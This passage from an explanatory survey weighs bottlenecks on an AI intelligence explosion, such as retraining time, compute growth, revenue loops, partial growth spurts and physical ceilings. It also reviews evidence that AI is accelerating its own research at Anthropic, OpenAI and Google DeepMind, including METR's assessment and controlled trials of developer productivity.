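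The same paper discusses a more speculative limit, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn concepts that people have already formed. A model trained only on science from before Newton, however much of it there was, would probably not arrive at general relativity. If AI can't form new concepts of this kind, progress might slow to the pace of experiments in the physical world. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence that AI does more than repeat what people have written, but they do not refute this hypothesis, since the conjectures and most of the concepts came from people. Even if this barrier kept each AI system near human level, a very large group of them might still achieve far more than any group of people.

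### Does every improvement need a new training run?

Training a leading model from scratch can take months, so AI researchers who think a thousand times faster than people might still have to wait for training to finish. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten the wait. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model. If researchers repeat this, successive runs last about 60, 20, 7 and 2 days.

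However, each step in that series needs another 30-fold gain. That takes about three years if efficiency triples every year, or five months if it doubles every month. The training run is shorter than either, so the search for better algorithms would set the pace at first. Retraining would become the main bottleneck only when researchers could find a 30-fold improvement in less time than a run takes. This supports Eth and Davidson's conclusion that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, although a minimum run length would still rule out a finite-time singularity.

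Companies can also improve AI without retraining it, by changing the prompts or the software around it. An agent that keeps redesigning its own software might make some gains, but Ord expects them to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

### What if training compute grows more slowly?

"Effective compute" is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* splits its yearly growth over the past decade into three parts: chips gave about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spent about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Together these multiplied effective compute by about 11 each year. The next table shows how much longer a thousandfold increase would take if some of this growth stopped.

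| What keeps improving | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 11-fold | 2.9 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

Spending is the part most likely to slow. If companies spent 1 percent of the world's output on AI chips and raised that by a factor of 2.5 every year, they would be spending the world's entire output after five years. The economist Basil Halperin calls this running out of GDP. Local opposition may become a limit sooner. In the first three months of 2026, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

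*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows how a hardware shortage could delay superintelligence after human-level AI arrives. In one scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI. The world has twice what human-level AI needs when the software for it is ready, and computing power then grows by 28 percent a year. Building enough for superintelligence would take nearly 16 years, however quickly the software improved. These figures are assumptions rather than estimates, and the wait depends heavily on the growth rate. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has done recently, the wait would be a little over three years.

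The table also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if computing power did not grow. That may be too generous, since some new algorithms seem to help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million then adds nothing, because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms.

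But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were looking for them. They expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to study how to do more with a fixed number. If chips became scarce, researchers could look instead for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

Final training runs also use only a small share of companies' research chips, about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies. A chip shortage might therefore slow progress mainly by limiting experiments, which makes Whitfill and Wu's unanswered question even more important.

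### How quickly can revenue buy more chips?

Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which help make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop already operates inside AI companies, even though AI has had little measurable effect on the economy as a whole. The loop could ease several of the limits above at once, because chips are used to train AI, run experiments and run AI systems that do research. More customers also provide more data.

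The loop is slow compared with software improvement. In Forethought's fast scenario, with a return to research of 3, AI software improves a thousandfold in less than three months. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase by only about a third in that time. New chips would therefore do little to sustain a software explosion that had run short of experiments. Over three years, the same growth rate gives 36 times as many chips, enough to restart stalled progress.

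AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors have paid for most of their spending because they expect much more revenue later. Their money speeds up the loop while they are confident, but the loop could break suddenly if a year of disappointing progress persuaded them to stop investing.

A loop through the whole economy would be slower still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. An economy that is 1.4 percent richer can buy 1.4 percent more chips with the same share of its income. The executives may be badly wrong about the future, but so far AI has helped AI companies get more chips by attracting a larger share of the world's money, not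 by making the world much richer, and that share cannot keep growing indefinitely.

### Could the acceleration be real but partial?

Growth could speed up for a while and then slow down again because AI is better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" very likely. They give the example of two processes that are both necessary, so that their computing costs add up:

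1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose AI can improve only the second process, which accounts for nine tenths of the cost at the start. If A starts at 1, A₁ is 10 and A₂ starts at about 1.1. Suppose also that A₂ takes six months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before.

| Improvement in A₂ | Months since the start | Overall efficiency (A) | Monthly growth in A since the previous row |
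|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | |
| 2 times | 6.0 | 1.8 | 10.5% |
| 4 times | 10.8 | 3.1 | 11.6% |
| 8 times | 14.6 | 4.7 | 11.7% |
| 16 times | 17.7 | 6.4 | 10.5% |
| 32 times | 20.2 | 7.8 | 8.4% |
| 64 times | 22.1 | 8.8 | 6.1% |

For more than a year, overall efficiency grows at a rising percentage rate, and an observer could reasonably conclude that an explosion had started. Then the first process takes up most of the remaining cost and growth slows, even though AI is improving the second process faster than ever. Overall efficiency cannot pass 10 unless somebody improves the first process too.

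An algorithm can also reach a limit on how much it can improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when it makes an existing model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Companies would have a strong incentive to direct their AI researchers to whatever was slowing progress, so progress might speed up, pause, and then speed up again.

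The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting better and better at AI research but improving slowly at most other work. The feedback loop requires only research skills. Other abilities may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, such as records of how experienced managers handle a difficult negotiation. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI could plausibly pass people at tuning algorithms long before it passes them at everything else.

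Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to extend beyond AI companies to other work that is easy to check, such as programming, much of mathematics and perhaps the computational search for new materials. Progress in messier fields could remain slow. AI companies would then earn less from customers in those fields, which would weaken the feedback loop in which revenue pays for more chips.

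A narrow acceleration might still broaden. An AI optimized only to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn new tasks from a few examples while doing them. That would help with the kinds of work for which there is little data.

### How much room is there above human level?

Every process of improvement must slow as it approaches a limit, and at the limit the return to research is zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. People differ widely in ability, and humanity as a whole is still gaining from specialisation and a larger population, which suggests human performance is not close to a maximum. Those first systems will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be a lot of room for more efficient learning.

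A rough calculation suggests that AI training could become about 160 times more efficient, or double in efficiency about seven times, before it matched the brain. This assumes that a leading model takes 10^26 operations to train and that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 in twenty years. The true figure could easily be ten times larger or smaller, and the comparison leaves out the work that evolution did before the brain started to learn. Training could also become more efficient than the brain, which is not the best possible learner.

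The physical limits on chips are much further away. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 250 million times as much energy for a single 16-bit operation. An operation has to erase many bits, but even if it erased 10,000, a perfect chip could be 25,000 times as efficient as the H100. Silicon chips may stop improving long before that, and further progress would then need another technology.

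Ord lists several ceilings of this kind. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may achieve far less than the best use of the same computing power. Training data may lack much of what a system would need to know, especially knowledge that people never put into words. Energy would eventually run short, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

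Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop long before AI reached the limits of intelligence itself, where some writers assume it would end. For instance, the system could become too large and complicated to improve, or some weakness in the AI that started the process could stop it. Two explosions with different starting points could therefore end at very different levels.

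## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at OpenAI they finish some research tasks without help. If this work removes real obstacles, AI should be improving faster than before. Researchers have looked for a change in the trend of AI capabilities and measured how much work AI does and how much time it saves. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because hiring more people or buying more chips can also steepen the trend, and engineers can write code much faster without making discoveries any sooner.

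### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics tests, and another from WeirdML, a coding test. Many curves can fit past data, so Epoch tested how well each one predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecast for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated.

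Progress had sped up on the first three measures. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. But several other accelerating curves did about as well on any single measure, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. These data can't show whether progress sped up once, as the two straight lines imply, or is following a hyperbola, which would describe an explosion.

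WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not recently trained their models for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

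The speed-up came in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research, so AI can hardly have caused it. The cause was either a new training method or several changes that arrived within a few months of one another.

Time horizons show a similar pattern. Anthropic puts their doubling time at about four months, down from seven. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so growth was very fast, but these examples don't show it accelerating. Three models from one company are a small sample, though, and the next one, Claude Mythos Preview, was already near the limit of what METR could measure.

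### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that outsiders do not normally see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

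They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a lot on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true value were closer to 1.3 or 3.

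Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but unreleased models make that hard to maintain. There could still have been both a jump and faster progress afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

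Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Readers cannot see the estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures or the details of possible bottlenecks. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

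Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

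Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

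### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so without AI's help it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

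In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested a simpler explanation in November 2026, that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The industry's trend steepened in 2024, but that was really OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's did not steepen until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor of two. No company has sped up a second time, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as it once did.

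This is a serious alternative, and METR thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. Its claim about AI is mostly about why the fast pace has continued since then, and its reasons for that claim are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's index should now follow a steeper but straight line.

Extra chips could also explain some of the acceleration. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but companies use most of their research chips for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. Accounting for this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

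Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If only labour changes, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. This second case does not count as self-sustaining acceleration, because a company with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it, although AI could be said to have caused it by making the extra chips worth buying.

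The money for more chips is arriving faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Combined growth can speed up even if growth at the two main companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, does not. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises.

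### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI labour did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains, capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and training compute is not growing any faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra speed.

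We can check this with the growth rates that *From AGI to ASI* gives for the past decade. Each year, computing power for training grew 3.75-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, so effective compute grew about 11-fold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow about 127-fold a year. If computing power still grew 3.75-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 34-fold a year, which is 3.2 times its old pace, counted in doublings. Under Cotra's own assumptions, it would be two to three times the old pace.

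If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and only labour speeds up, then making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires the square of that increase in labour, or four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep speeding up to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the required labour speed-up is roughly ten times, as if every researcher did ten days' work in one. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

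The two numbers agree surprisingly well, but neither is reliable. If we start from 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, the same steps give 1.9 for algorithms and only about 3.5 for labour, even before allowing for harder ideas. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and previous METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

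### OpenAI's training record

Evidence from OpenAI avoids some of these difficulties. On 22 November 2026, the company published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes a record of its models' loss on OpenAI's own code after initial training (pretraining loss). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

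Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it cannot directly explain this break. More chips alone cannot explain it either. With the old scaling exponent of 0.05, making the loss fall seven times as fast would mean raising the yearly growth factor of computing power to the seventh power, so fourfold growth would have to become about 16,000-fold. OpenAI must have found better methods or better data, unless the code itself became easier to predict. It may have, because AI-written code may be more regular than human code and more similar to what models produce.

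The record doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements. In its post, OpenAI describes the large effect of AI as still to come, writing that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A lower loss on one company's code is also a narrower result than better performance at most intellectual work.

### Can AI do the research itself?

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

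These real tasks are more relevant than a benchmark, but researchers choose which ones to hand over. The success rate understates the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve, and overstates it if researchers learn which tasks suit them. Still, 46 percent looks low beside METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, yet months later OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of real three-hour research tasks. The models differ, but the gap suggests that well-defined test tasks are considerably easier than the work inside an AI lab.

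Even so, OpenAI finds the agents useful enough to use heavily. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI's actual cost is presumably lower.

Anthropic's results show the same contrast between fixed goals and open ones. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small AI model train as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Agents also did well on a less defined problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of cumulative work and $18,000 of computing power. But people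 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing experiments is closer to what people call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was smooth, AI matched the best expert attempts only in the summer of 2026.

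This matters for the shortage of chips for experiments, because a researcher who learns the same amount from half the computing power effectively has twice as many chips. It is the best evidence so far that AI can ease that shortage. However, *TasteVal* covers only eight tasks, and it tests how to investigate a question that somebody else has set. Choosing the question may be harder, and the results of that choice can take years to judge.

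### What does eight times as much code mean?

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

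Thomas Kwa of METR argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that the figure still implies a large gain. The calculation assumes that coding took up half of researchers' time before AI and that AI speeds up only coding. If coding and other work combine in the simplest standard way, with equal weights, eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. The next table shows the results for three elasticities of substitution, assuming that researchers divide their time sensibly.

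| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in a researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so only a very large speed-up could have produced eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel.

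The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and output grew by a factor of 2.1. If half of the remaining code does almost nothing for research, that factor falls to 1.5. Both assumptions are plausible, since people who can get code easily write small tools that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Another entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

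Under the formula Tadepalli uses, even a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast, because experiments still need chips.

### What have controlled trials shown?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The models date from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result no longer shows what current AI can do, but it is still the best reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

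Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI prevents the bias that arises when people choose to use AI on the tasks that suit it. This works only if developers will do some tasks without AI, and many no longer will. METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50 percent of the developers in its newer study were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The most active AI users probably did not take part at all.

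If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial will understate how much time AI saves. Suppose ten tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 54 minutes and the other five to 20, saving 38 percent of the total time. If a developer withholds four of the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving on the remaining six is only 19 percent. METR therefore thinks its new estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers, and expects the bias to grow as AI improves. It thinks the problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error for now.

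Measuring speed can also produce the opposite error, overstating how much AI helps. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) separated how much faster people finish their tasks from how much more valuable their work becomes. Someone who uses AI to make an elaborate chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if a rough sketch would have done as well, the research has gained very little. Speed can also understate the gain, for example when AI lets someone take on a more important problem. The Anthropic poll that found a fourfold gain asked about projects people would have worked on even without AI, to try to avoid overstating the gain, but it still relied on their impressions.

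### Google DeepMind's contrary evidence

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

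Google DeepMind's result is useful partly because the company has the same kind of tools as Anthropic. AI can evidently write most of a laboratory's code without visibly changing the pace of its progress, so we can't conclude from Anthropic's 80 percent figure alone that research has sped up. The companies' results may differ because Google DeepMind uses AI less effectively, because its index is less sensitive, or because Anthropic's speed-up has other causes. Outsiders cannot compare the two companies' internal indices.

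Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict the report. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models, or to AI helping with development in the broad sense, which need not raise the overall rate of progress. His comment is weaker evidence than the October report, which gives a measurement and explains the one exception, but it is a reason to ask for an updated measurement.

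### Which growth patterns are now less likely?

Sub-linear growth over time no longer describes AI progress in programming and mathematics well. A logarithmic or square-root path would have produced smaller gains in 2026 than in 2024, but the gains were larger on the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and Anthropic's internal index. A smooth change of scale would not remove a sharp upward break. Epoch tested nothing slower than a straight line, but where a straight line fits badly because progress sped up, a slowing curve would fit worse. On WeirdML, a straight line fit best among the curves Epoch tested, and a slowing curve might have done as well or better. Nobody has a comparable record for management, diplomacy or most other work without quick, clear answers.

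The measures that accelerated also make an unchanged pace since 2023 look unlikely. The main exception is Google DeepMind's steady index, which covers one company.

Telling a single speed-up from one that continues is much harder. On dprkay's graph, Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year. It should rise by about the same amount over the next year if the speed-up has finished, or by about 42 points if the pace doubles again smoothly over that year. That 13-point difference should be visible if the benchmarks can still distinguish between strong models, but METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated.

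*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training; researchers saw only "signs of life".

The new data count against the strictest view of computing power as a bottleneck. If labour and experiments matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort. METR's central estimates are that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Algorithms would then have had to improve about 2.6 times as fast as before, which exceeds that limit. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, algorithms needed to improve only 1.7 times as fast, which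 is within the limit. So a strong bottleneck remains possible if METR's lower estimate is right, or if Tadepalli is right about the extra research chips.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimates, has a similarly mixed view. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. For an explosion, better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to raise total research effort, and that effort has to produce even better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than before, the second somewhat stronger and the third a little stronger. Chips could still become a bottleneck later, and some new algorithms may work only if training runs keep getting larger.

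No measurement yet tests self-sustaining acceleration directly, because none of the companies has held its chips, staff and spending constant while AI improved. It is also unknown whether Anthropic has passed the calibrated threshold of a 15 percent gain in research productivity per index point, because the relevant figures are either staff impressions or redacted.
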